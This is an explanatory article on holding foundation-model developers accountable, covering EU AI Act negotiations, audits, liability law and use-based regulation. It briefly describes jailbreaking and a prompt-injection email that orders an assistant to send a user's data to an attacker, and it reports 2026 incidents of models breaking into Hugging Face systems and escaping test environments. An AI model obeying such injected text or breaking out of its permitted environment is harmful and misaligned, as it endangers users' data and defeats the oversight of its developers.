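# Accountability for powerful foundation models: visibility, risk assessment and the duties of developers

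## What foundation models are and what accountability for them means

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that a developer trains on broad data and that the developer or others can adapt to many tasks. The models behind chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are foundation models, as are some models that work with images, computer code or protein sequences. Many products rely on relatively few of these models, so a fault or a dangerous ability in one of them can affect hospitals, banks, schools and software firms at the same time. Legislators, researchers and the companies disagree about what the developers owe the public.

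### Foundation model, general-purpose AI model, frontier model

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), written by more than a hundred people at Stanford University, introduced the term "foundation model" for any model trained on broad data, usually by self-supervision at scale, that people can adapt to a wide range of downstream tasks. In self-supervision, the training task comes from the data itself, without human labelling. The developer hides a word in a sentence, the model predicts it, and the training process uses the error to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training this way on enormous amounts of text produces abilities that nobody programmed. OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion, could perform a new task from a written description alone, although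 nobody had specifically trained it to do so or anticipated that it could.

The Stanford group worried about this unpredictability in combination with reuse. By 2021 almost every leading system for processing language was adapted from one of a few models, and an adapted model inherits the original's flaws, including those nobody has found yet. The group chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished and must be built on before it is useful. They did not intend it as praise, and in *Reflections on Foundation Models*, Bommasani and Liang (2021) called the existing foundations shaky in significant ways. They also noted that large language models are only the best-known part of the class.

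European Union law uses the term "general-purpose AI model", which does not cover quite the same models as "foundation model". The definition in the EU's AI Act of 2024, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, is based on what a model can do. A model must display "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks; training on large amounts of data appears only as a typical case. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb that combines training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) with the type of output (language, or images and video made from text). A model of protein sequences, which Bommasani and Liang count as a foundation model, would normally not qualify, nor would a model that can only transcribe speech, however much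 compute its developer used to train it. The Act's definition also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so an unreleased foundation model in a laboratory may not yet be a general-purpose AI model in the legal sense.

"Frontier model" is the loosest of these terms. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early policy paper, reserved it for highly capable foundation models that could plausibly have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The paper noted that binding rules would need a much more precise definition, and that a model can leave the category as society's defences improve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any general-purpose model or system whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. A model that trails the leader by eighteen months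 fails the second test but could still meet the first if it is as dangerous as it was on release. Both tests share the idea of a foundation model at or near the highest capability of its time. Several laws identify such models by training compute, which a developer can estimate in advance.

Laws also use different terms for the large-scale harms that prompt special rules for these models, and each law sets its own definition of which harms count. EU law uses the term "systemic risk", which it ties to the capabilities of the most advanced models and to effects that can spread across the whole chain of products. The corresponding American term is "catastrophic risk".

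### From the training run to the finished product

*A law for foundation models*, a 2023 commentary published on the OECD's AI policy website, describes a hypothetical case involving GPT-4 that is still useful if a newer model is substituted. A European firm builds the model into human resources software. A city buys the software to automate its online application process, and someone applies for a job at the city hall.

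The chain starts with data, which people create for their own purposes and the developer collects and filters. During training, the developer controls nearly everything that determines the model's later abilities, and often nobody else knows what data it used, how it designed the model or how much compute it used. EU law partly limits this secrecy by requiring a developer that can foresee its model crossing the compute threshold for the heaviest duties to notify the European Commission within two weeks, which may be before training ends. The Commission also counts a model's "lifecycle" from the start of the large pre-training run, which builds its general capabilities, and includes the same developer's later work on the model.

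Testing follows training, though in practice the two overlap. The developer runs capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do something dangerous or important, such as carry out a cyberattack, and it chooses most of these tests itself. Outside testers who want more than public access usually need a contract with the developer. Brundage and colleagues report that the public rarely sees the terms and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Such testing still has value, because government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States have found safety problems before release that developers then addressed. Testers cannot know at this point how the model will eventually be used, for example to review a city's job applications. As a substitute, Bommasani and colleagues proposed measuring performance on a representative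 set of likely tasks and publishing the figures, much as manufacturers publish data sheets for metals and plastics.

A developer may use a model inside the company before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. During this internal use, there are no customers to notice faults, and Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer might keep certain dangerous systems entirely in-house, where tests of public products would not cover them. The European Commission treats internal use as equivalent to placing a model on the market when that use is essential for providing a product or service to third parties or affects the rights of people in the EU.

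When releasing a model, the developer decides how much control to keep. It can keep the model on servers it controls and let customers send requests through an interface. Or it can publish the model's parameters, also called weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer of such an open-weight model gives up control over later use. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, explains that the Act treats open models more lightly because it is impractical to hold the original developer to some duties once it no longer controls the model. This lighter treatment does not apply to models with systemic risk.

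Next, other companies adapt the model. A fine-tuner trains it further on specialised data. An integrator, here the software firm, builds it into a product, sets the product's purpose and adds filters and rules. The integrator knows what the product is for, which the developer may not, but has to rely on the developer's account of much of the model's earlier development. The 2023 commentary criticised this problem in the Commission's original 2021 draft, under which the downstream firm would have been fully responsible for training choices made by somebody else, with penalties of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, without being able to inspect the training data. The Act as adopted requires the model's developer to give integrators documentation on its capabilities and limits. A fine-tuner takes on a developer's duties only if it modifies the model substantially, and then its documentation has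 to cover only the modification. The Commission's indicator of a substantial modification is the use of more than a third of the original training compute.

The city, the last organisation in the chain, decides which staff use the tool, what information they enter and whether a person reviews a rejection. The applicant sees only a decision, but the city can also see results that no laboratory test would show, such as a sudden fall in the number of older applicants who reach an interview.

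In ordinary usage, the company that trains the model is the developer, and whoever puts it to use in a product or an organisation is a deployer. EU law divides these roles slightly differently. It uses "provider" for both the company that markets the model and the software firm that supplies the finished system, and "deployer" for the city that uses that system. One company can also fill all of these roles. Sector rules, meaning laws that govern a field of use such as employment or medicine, apply most directly to the later steps in this chain, and it is disputed whether they leave a gap at the earlier ones.

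### Who answers, to whom, for what, with what consequence

Accountability is a relation between a party that acts and a party entitled to an explanation. Any accountability arrangement has to specify who answers, to whom, for what, and what happens if the answer is unsatisfactory.

Suppose that the city's tool does turn down older applicants at an unusual rate. It is not obvious who should answer for this, because the city chose the tool, the software firm set its criteria, and the bias may have come from the model. Teichmann suggests dividing duties by who controls a risk, who can foresee it, who benefits and who is capable of dealing with it. In this case, those criteria would probably spread the burden over all three organisations. They could be accountable to the applicant, a court, a regulator, the developer's customers or the public. A company can answer for harm that occurred, for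 the truth of what it said about its model, or for the care it took beforehand, and each requires different evidence. The consequences could include bad publicity, damages, a fine or an order to withdraw the model.

Many existing arrangements settle only some of these questions. A safety framework, for example, is a developer's written account of how it assesses severe risks, what thresholds it uses and what it does when a model reaches one. If the developer publishes it voluntarily, the public knows who has promised what, but a developer that breaks a promise may face no consequence beyond damage to its reputation. A lawsuit can impose real consequences, but the person suing may have no way to find out what happened during training.

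Visibility, risk assessment and enforcement supply the missing parts of accountability. Visibility is what people outside the developer can learn about a model, including its training, safeguards, use and incidents. It enables the party entitled to an explanation to ask for one. Risk assessment helps establish what the developer must answer for. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, and without some estimate of both, nobody can judge whether a developer took enough care. Enforcement imposes the consequences. Who must answer depends on how a law defines its scope.

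Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models owe different information to different audiences, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory arm, can request technical documentation on architecture, training, computing resources and energy consumption. Downstream firms receive separate information on intended tasks and integration, and the public gets a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Under the Act, serious incidents include deaths, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. US statutes use the term "critical safety incident" for the events a developer must report, such as theft of a model's weights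 or loss of control over the model. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and enforcement through fines began on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

### Evaluation, audit and adequacy assessment

People often use these words interchangeably, which causes much confusion because a developer can pass one kind of check and fail another.

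An evaluation measures how a model performs under particular conditions, such as how many of fifty simulated computer networks it breaks into. The result is not enough to determine whether the developer should release the model.

An audit is an outside check of whether a developer's claims are true or whether the developer complies with a stated rule. Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to run the break-in test before every release. An auditor goes through the past year's records, finds six releases but only five tests, and reports the missing one. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming a single claim, such as a figure for training compute, and "assessment" for any activity that involves evaluation, verification or both. They define an audit broadly, as a review of a company's practices as a whole against its own policies, regulation and industry best practice,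 which requires access to confidential information. Under some proposals, this work would go to an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that government licenses or designates to assess AI developers.

An adequacy assessment is a judgement on whether the developer's measures are good enough. Even if the developer has run all six tests and followed its framework exactly, an assessor may conclude that the framework is too lenient, for example because a model that breaks into forty networks out of fifty needs stronger safeguards than the framework requires. The framework alone cannot settle this, because it is what the assessor is judging. EU law includes a version of this assessment. A provider can show compliance by following a code of practice officially approved as adequate. If it takes another route, it must argue to the European Commission that its own means of compliance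 are adequate, and the Commission assesses the argument.

### Four positions

Views on developers' duties fall roughly into four positions. The first is that existing law on liability, consumer protection and particular sectors is enough, with no need for further duties specific to developers. The second is that developers of the most capable models should have to disclose how they manage risk, and outsiders can then decide how to respond. The third adds independent auditors with access to what the developer keeps confidential. Brundage and colleagues advocate this; several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have a professional stake as well as expertise. The fourth gives a public authority the power to demand information, judge it and impose sanctions, and the AI Act is a working example.

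Hardly anyone holds one of these positions in pure form. Brundage and colleagues describe auditing as a complement to regulation, and the AI Act contains its own disclosure duties. The table compares the emphasis of each position on the five points where they differ.

| | Existing law | Disclosure | Independent audit | Public authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Anyone who causes harm or breaks a sector's rules | Developers of the most capable models | Frontier developers as whole companies, including internal use | Developers that market such models, with heavier duties for the most capable |
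| **What outsiders must see** | What courts and sector regulators can demand in a given case | Published safety frameworks, test results and incident reports | Confidential material for auditors, a summary for the public | Whatever the authority requests, with part of it public |
| **What risk assessments can prove** | Little in isolation from a particular use | Enough to inform debate, if others can examine the method | Enough to rely on, at a stated level of assurance | Enough to justify duties and restrictions, after official review |
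| **Whether auditors can be independent** | A matter for customers and insurers | Less pressing, since researchers and the press do the checking | Yes, given rules on payment, conflicts of interest and accreditation | Not sufficiently to replace officials |
| **How enforcement works** | Damages and existing penalties | Penalties for silence or false statements | Loss of customers, insurance or contracts after a bad report | Fines, orders and limits on release |

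## The case for duties on developers beyond sector rules

Supporters of disclosure, independent audits and public supervision want different remedies, but they agree that sector rules can apply too late and miss some users. Sector regulators supervise the organisations that use a model, after those organisations have chosen a use for it. Some serious harms depend on what the developer did during training and testing, and the developer may be the only party that can detect or remove the cause. By the time a health or banking regulator notices a problem, the same model may be part of many other products, or used by people whom no sector regulator supervises. This argument does not assume that today's models are catastrophically dangerous.

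*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, argued for duties on developers of the most capable models because of three problems: dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, developers struggle to make a released model safe, and models spread quickly. Its authors include employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which such rules would bind. This is no reason to dismiss the argument, though the paper itself warns that regulators who rely on industry expertise can end up favouring the industry.

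### Unexpected capabilities, unsafe deployment and proliferation

Developers can forecast a model's average error on its training task because it falls fairly smoothly as they add compute and data. Individual skills improve less regularly. The paper cites modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, which all improved abruptly in larger models.

Some researchers call these jumps a mirage created by the scoring. Suppose a task takes ten independent steps and the scorer accepts only a perfect answer. A model that gets each step right half the time succeeds in about one attempt in a thousand. If its accuracy per step rises steadily to 90%, it succeeds in about 35% of attempts, and at 99%, in about 90%. The score jumps even though the underlying skill has grown gradually. *Frontier AI Regulation* argues in response that the abrupt measure is often the one people care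 about, such as whether a self-driving car crashes, and that nobody knows in advance which gradual measure would predict it. The objection gives some hope that developers will learn to forecast dangerous skills, but until they do, they still have to test for them.

Testing before release is also incomplete, because a model's abilities can grow afterwards. Customers fine-tune it, connect it to search engines and other tools, or find better ways to prompt it. Telling a language model to reason step by step, for example, improved its answers considerably. Testing can miss flaws too. Years after OpenAI first released GPT-3, a user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

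Evidence from 2026 supports a moderate version of this premise. Brundage and colleagues reported pre-release findings from government institutes, which show that developers' own checks miss problems and that outside testers can catch some of them in time. The 2023 paper listed disinformation, cyberattacks and chemical weapons as dangers, and in June 2026 Teichmann named much the same risks as ones that developers can foresee. It remains hard to predict which model will acquire a dangerous ability, and when.

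A developer that knows what its model can do may still be unable to prevent misuse. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get round the training (jailbreaking). In a prompt injection attack, the harmful instruction is in material that the model processes. For example, an email may look innocent to its recipient but contain text that an AI assistant treats as an order to send the recipient's data to the attacker. Developers also cannot block every dangerous output, because the same persuasive paragraph may be an internal company message or part of a propaganda campaign. This supports opponents of special duties, who argue that safety depends on context, since the developer does not see how the paragraph will be used. The difficulty of preventing misuse justifies a duty to build and test safeguards, but it is a weak reason to make the developer alone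 responsible for misuse.

Proliferation makes mistakes harder to reverse. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a trained one cost far less, so many more people could misuse a model than could build one. Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its language model LLaMA in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites in breach of the terms. Researchers at Stanford then fine-tuned LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT for less than $600. Building a rival from scratch took longer. DeepMind had a model that outperformed GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced it, and an open equivalent of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, took two years.

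*Frontier AI Regulation* warns that these cases may not be typical and that an imitation may lack some of the original's abilities. The cases date from 2020 to 2023, so they are a poor guide to how fast a 2026 model's abilities would spread. But they do show that a developer can permanently lose control of a model, which is enough to justify care before release and protection against theft. Rapid spread is also a problem for the paper's own proposal, which works only while few organisations can afford to train a dangerous model. The paper concedes that if millions could, governments might have to put more effort into regulating use and defending against attacks.

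### Control, information and shared dependence

Other arguments for duties on developers do not depend on models having extreme capabilities. Teichmann takes one of these, the argument from control, from product safety law, in which manufacturers have the main duties because they control the design. The developer controls training and the deployer controls everyday use, so this argument divides responsibility between them. A software firm can filter the model's output and a fine-tuner can train it further, but neither can change the original training. With an open-weight model, the argument applies mainly before release.

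The developer also has information that others can see only if it chooses to share it, including its test results, the failures it knows about and complaints from other customers. A buyer can test the model for its own purpose but cannot tell whether the developer has already seen the same failures elsewhere. Buyers could demand this information by contract, and a large bank might succeed, but smaller firms often face take-it-or-leave-it terms, as the European Parliament (2024) observed in its June 2023 amendments to the draft AI Act.

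This argument is compatible with the claim that capabilities arise unexpectedly if the duty is to run the tests that a careful company would run and pass on the results. A developer cannot disclose what it does not know, so if it tested properly and still missed something, it would have met that duty.

The European Parliament noted that firms can reuse each foundation model in countless other systems, so one fault can recur in all of them. Faults in ordinary software components can recur this way too, but an engineer can often find and patch a faulty line of code. A model's fault may be spread across billions of parameters, and each customer's adaptations may remove it, hide it or change how it appears. A buyer that uses two suppliers for safety gains little if both build on the same model. The strength of this argument from shared dependence depends on how often faults survive adaptation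 and how many products share a model, so a less capable model with many customers can matter more than a more capable one with few.

Some harms occur outside any regulated sector. Thieves can steal a model's weights before its release, and a developer can use a dangerous model internally. Hospital and banking rules don't cover a criminal who uses a chat assistant directly, and *Frontier AI Regulation* points out that criminals and hostile states are harder to regulate than companies in safety-critical industries. Criminal law still applies to a thief or an attacker, but usually after the damage. Before then, only the developer can take precautions, and no sector regulator is responsible for checking whether it did.

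### One fault in a hospital, a bank and a school

Suppose that a base model has an undiscovered fault and tends to ignore corrections near the end of long documents. Three software firms each build a product on it. A hospital uses one to summarise patient records, a bank uses another to summarise loan applications, and a school uses the third to prepare reports on pupils who may need extra time in exams. Regulators' powers differ between countries, but assume that each regulator can inspect the organisations in its sector and stop them from using a product.

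| | What goes wrong | What the sector regulator can order |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital** | The summary omits an allergy that a doctor added late in the record | Stop using the tool, check the affected records and inform patients |
| **Bank** | The summary uses an old income figure, and the bank rejects the loan | Suspend the tool and reconsider the rejected applications |
| **School** | The report omits a revised assessment, and the pupil gets no extra time | Withdraw the reports and reassess the pupils |

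These orders protect people faster than retraining a model would. But each regulator sees what looks like a local mistake. The health regulator may suspect the hospital's record-keeping, and the banking supervisor may suspect the software firm's settings. With the powers assumed here, none of the regulators can make the developer hand over its test results, warn its other customers, correct the base model or postpone the next version. Nobody is assigned to compare the three cases. Even if all three orders succeed, the fault remains in every other product built on the model.

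A regulator with power over its sector's suppliers would do better and might trace the fault back to the developer, but it would still act for only one sector. Better records at deployers would also help. Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, deployers will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months and suspend a system that poses a risk, as Teichmann explains. Those logs could let the developer reproduce the error, if somebody can require the developer to investigate.

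The example supports requiring developers to investigate reports, warn customers and correct known faults. It does not establish that an authority should approve models before release, because an approval test could also have missed the fault. The hospital, the bank and the school would still have to check the output themselves.

### How EU law moved from uses to models

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems by use. It banned some uses, set strict requirements for high-risk ones and required transparency for certain others. The Commission expected high-risk systems to make up no more than 5% to 15% of applications. Suppliers of pre-trained models only had to cooperate with the firms that used those models. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an early analysis of the eventual deal, the Commission had narrow models in mind, such as image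 classifiers, and assumed that the firm building a high-risk system would obtain whatever information it needed.

The member states, negotiating through the Council of the EU, changed course several times. The Council's draft excluded general-purpose AI under Slovenia's presidency, then gained a separate title on it under France's. The common position of 6 December 2022, which the Council's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) summarises, extended some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that firms might integrate into high-risk ones, but left the details to later legislation. A developer could have avoided these requirements by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only days before the Council adopted this position, and by January the chatbot had more than 100 million users.

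Parliament was moving more slowly and had time to react. It adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. A new Article 28b placed duties on the provider of every foundation model, including models under free and open-source licences. Before marketing a model, the provider had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It also had to examine its data for bias, register the model and write documentation for downstream firms. Parliament justified these duties by citing the models' complexity and unexpected impact, along with downstream firms' lack of control over development and the resulting imbalance of power. It acknowledged in the same amendments that expertise in assessing such models was lacking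 and that methods for third-party audits were still under development, so outsiders could not yet reliably check the proof of safety it was asking developers to provide.

Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023) argues that independent open-source developers could not have met these duties. Open Future and partners including GitHub and Hugging Face, which host open-source software and models, had proposed basic duties for all foundation models and further duties for models that well-resourced companies deploy at scale. By mid-November, Spain, which then held the Council presidency, had proposed a similar two-tier compromise.

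France, Germany and Italy rejected this case in an informal negotiating document, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the Act regulates applications because the risks come from how people apply AI, not from the technology. For foundation models, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document with details such as the number of parameters, the intended use, known limitations and the results of bias studies and security tests. A governance body could check the cards and would publicise suspected violations. There would be no sanctions at first, but lawmakers could add them if developers repeatedly failed to correct breaches.

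Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* called this a U-turn that made a tiered compromise less likely. Open Future dismissed "mandatory self-regulation" as an oxymoron and argued that even the best-funded companies would avoid the costs of transparency unless the law required it. The phrase makes some sense, since a law can require a document and leave its contents largely to industry. The proposal also conceded part of the governments' principle. If all the risk lay in applications, there would be little reason to require security information about every foundation model. In effect, the three governments accepted the argument from information but postponed the question of enforcement.

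The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, as *Europe agrees landmark AI regulation deal* reported. They kept two tiers, with documentation and transparency duties for every general-purpose model and the heavier duties only for models with systemic risk. Parliament secured binding rules, but the broad duty to reduce risks that it had sought applied only to the upper tier. Codes of practice remained as a way to show compliance with what were now legal duties.

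The negotiators considered thresholds for the upper tier ranging from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP. They agreed to presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in that tier, but allowed its provider to argue that the model does not present systemic risks.

### Which duties follow for which models

Control and information justify only modest duties for developers of all foundation models. A developer of any size can describe what its model does, state its known limits and report serious faults to the firms that build on it. Shared dependence justifies more work only when many products rely on the model. That work could include investigating complaints from different sectors and warning every customer. Imposing duties on either basis for a student's experimental model with no users would create paperwork and protect almost nobody.

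The three problems described in *Frontier AI Regulation* justify heavier duties, including tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testers, strong protection against theft and sometimes a decision not to release. These duties make sense only for models that could plausibly be dangerous. To spare small and academic developers, the paper suggested exempting models trained with less than about 10^26 FLOP, which it estimated would cost around $100 million or more. Parliament's Article 28b had no such exemption, and its requirements went well beyond what a developer's control over an ordinary model and information about it can justify.

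However, the line between tiers has to be measurable. In a joint letter with other industry bodies, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2023) objected that nobody can measure whether a model is "high-impact". A compute threshold avoids that problem, but compute is only an indirect measure of danger. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* pointed out that smaller models with more and better training data could already outperform larger ones, so a fixed threshold becomes less accurate over time. This is a good reason to revise the threshold and use other evidence alongside it. Treating all models alike instead would either burden harmless ones or neglect dangerous ones.

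The three problems are reasons for heavier duties, but such duties also have drawbacks. *Frontier AI Regulation* lists slower innovation, more market power for companies that obtain licences, and governments abusing their control over development. Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules, although a law that covers every model offered in a market gives them less reason to leave. These drawbacks are easiest to justify where a mistake would be severe and irreversible, and they count most against licensing, which would require developers to get government approval before releasing a model.

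The December deal did not clearly accommodate the argument from shared dependence. The Commission could consider a model's reach when deciding whether it belonged in the upper tier, and the deal presumed that reach to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access. That criterion fits the argument. But the deal defined systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, and *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* asked whether this would exclude familiar risks of smaller models even when they become systemic. The model that ignores late corrections could have far more than 10,000 business users without being exceptionally capable. Its provider could then argue that the fault, however widespread, falls outside the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk.

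## The case for regulating uses and relying on existing law

People who want to regulate uses of AI argue that a faulty base model harms nobody until a hospital, a bank or a school relies on it. They think the law should apply where harm occurs, and that courts and sector regulators already have most of the tools they need. Some of these people oppose any rules on how developers build general-purpose models. Their view is often confused with that of the White House, which wants developers to take on safety duties voluntarily.

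### Safety depends on context

In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge a model's safety without knowing where and how people will use it. In one of their examples, a phishing attacker asks a model for an email telling an employee that a deadline is near and that she must open an attachment. The email is ordinary, and the harmful part is the attachment, which the model never receives. To ensure that a model never writes phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all.

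Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in biology, where most questions that a would-be bioterrorist might ask are about general laboratory work. A propagandist can mislead people without false statements by having a model summarise news stories accurately and adding the misleading context himself. They cite research that found true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones.

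They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses stop phishing emails whether a person or a machine wrote them. Safety training in the model will block some innocent requests and let through harmful ones that look innocent. Older branches of engineering take a similar view. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, note that safety engineers traditionally assess a self-driving car together with the roads, speed limits and weather it will meet. Frontier model researchers usually study properties that don't depend on the application, such as a model's ability to evade human control.

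The argument is narrower than the essay's title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. They originally listed intimate images of adults made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model has no way to check for consent. Many developers block all nudity for this reason, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a worthwhile tradeoff. So even where a model lacks context, refusing can be sensible if innocent users lose little by it. They lose much less when a model refuses to draw nudes than when it refuses to write emails.

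A direct reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, proposes deciding case by case whether a safety measure belongs in the model, in the product or at the point of use. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this, since they say that training and testing models for safety is not useless. But their examples show only that a developer cannot prevent all misuse. A safeguard that stops half of the attempts may still be worth having, and a law can require reasonable safeguards without requiring them to stop every attempt.

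### Control over models concentrates power

Jeremy Howard, of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, objected to rules on models for a different reason, fearing that they would give a few companies more power than any state. He made this case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to *Frontier AI Regulation* and the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act. About six weeks earlier, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) had argued that the greatest risks of a technology have historically come from the people who control it.

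Howard compares a foundation model to a computer or a pen, whose manufacturers cannot rule out misuse. If regulators insist on safe models anyway, developers have to keep the full model to themselves and sell access through a restricted service such as ChatGPT. Their own staff can still retrain the model, study its parameters, use it without limits, and build the next model with it faster than outsiders could. Rich companies and governments would train their own models, and criminals would get one by theft, bribery or blackmail. Everyone else would depend on the restricted service. A licensing board would add to the danger, because established companies could influence its decisions about who may compete with them.

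Howard also claims that limits on training are impossible to enforce, because people could pool ordinary gaming computers over the internet. This seems to contradict his fear of concentration, since unenforceable rules should not keep models in a few hands. He answers that the rules would restrain only people who obey them. That is consistent, but it applies only to licences and bans on release, because a duty to publish test results does not take a model away from anybody.

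Howard supports several duties of this kind. He would require information about how developers built their models and datasets, much like nutrition labels on food. He would also require anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it, with safety checks and audits beforehand in some cases.

Concentration can also happen without regulation. Howard himself cites Google's data, chips and data centres as advantages for large companies. Unregulated developers still have the full models and know more about them than governments do. Howard's remedy is open-weight models, which would let many more people find and counter threats. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor reported that open models added little risk in automatically finding software flaws, compared with existing tools, but substantial risk in creating intimate images without consent. The finding on software flaws predates the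 AI agents of 2026, so it is weak evidence about them.

Howard's argument also depends on comparing only two futures. If AI progress stalls, he reasons, rules on models are at worst unnecessary, because ordinary liability can deal with misuse. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, the same rules could lead to disaster. He leaves out a middle possibility, in which models can do serious damage without making their owners more powerful than states, and modest duties on developers are easiest to defend in that case.

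Events in 2026 that involved no misuse by customers have also weakened his claim that developing a model cannot be harmful because models cause no harm until someone uses them. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* describes one case in which OpenAI admitted that a combination of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems and reached its production database. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed cases in which models got out of their test environments.

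Howard could reply that a test is a use if the developer connects the model to a system that can act. That fits his definition, but regulating uses would then require somebody to regulate tests inside the laboratory, which no health or banking regulator does. Korzekwa (2023) had already objected, in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, that many AI policy proposals fail to confront the realities of creating powerful AI safely. The incidents are less of a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote mainly about misuse and said that their argument applies less strongly to accidents.

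### What courts and regulators can already do

Suppose the hospital's AI tool omits an allergy from a summary, a doctor prescribes the wrong drug and the patient suffers a permanent injury. The patient doesn't need an AI law to sue for negligence. She has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person or company would have, and thereby caused the injury. The hospital is the easiest defendant to sue, because its records will show whether anyone checked the summary.

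Courts have already held deployers responsible in simpler cases. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website misinformed him about bereavement fares. The passenger did not have to find out who had developed the chatbot.

A claim against the developer is harder. The patient would have to show what tests a careful developer would have run, but the industry has no settled standard and the company holds most of the evidence. Under product liability, she need not prove carelessness, only that the product was defective and that the defect injured her. Courts have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026. It also lets courts order a company to disclose evidence.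 If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help someone whose only loss was a loan or extra time in an exam.

Consumer protection law deals with what companies tell their customers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices whatever technology is involved. If a developer advertises that its model reads long documents reliably and knows that it does not, the commission can act without tracing any particular injury. But this law gives the commission little basis to act when the developer made no claim.

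Causation is hard to prove in all the injured patient's claims. In common-law countries, she must usually show that the defendant more likely than not caused her injury. If the evidence leaves the base model, the software firm's settings and the hospital's record-keeping as equally likely causes, the probability for each is about 33%, so she could lose against all three defendants even though one of them must be responsible. The developer's test results might settle the question, if the developer ran the right tests and kept the results.

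Misuse by a third party is harder still. Under the usual rule, as Howard describes it, someone who does harm with a general-purpose tool is liable, and the toolmaker is liable only if it was negligent or clearly and directly contributed to the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor are less confident that existing law is enough, and write that nobody has a good understanding of how to allocate liability for misuse. They think that developers morally owe society some of the costs, since they profit from the benefits, but that the law has no way to make them pay. As a first step, they would require everyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. They accept new duties on companies that run models, even though they reject the idea that safety is a property of the model itself.

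Liability law is also less effective at deterring very large harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Take a company worth $20 billion whose model has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, but the company expects to lose only $200 million, since bankruptcy caps its loss. It has no financial reason to spend $1 billion on a precaution that would remove the risk, even though society would gain from it. Compulsory insurance could partly correct this, but it would be a new duty on developers.

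Defenders of existing law can answer that legislators should repair liability law where it fails, as the EU directive does, before they regulate models. This is a good answer for ordinary harms with an identifiable victim, but it is weaker where compensation comes too late or where nobody kept the records a court would need.

### Britain's regulator-led approach

The United Kingdom has tried to govern AI mostly through existing regulators. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) describes a framework of laws on matters such as data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety, with no general AI statute. The employment rules apply to a biased hiring tool whatever model it uses, and the regulator that applies them knows the field. This approach also suits a country that hosts few of the leading developers, because the country can control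 what a British hospital does more easily than what a Californian laboratory does.

The government tests frontier models through its AI Security Institute (AISI), which has technical expertise but no power to compel anyone. Its access depends on the goodwill of developers and foreign governments. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models. AISI had resumed testing by 12 October 2026, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A law giving AISI a right of access might not have overcome the block, but it would have given developers a legal reason to press for an exception.

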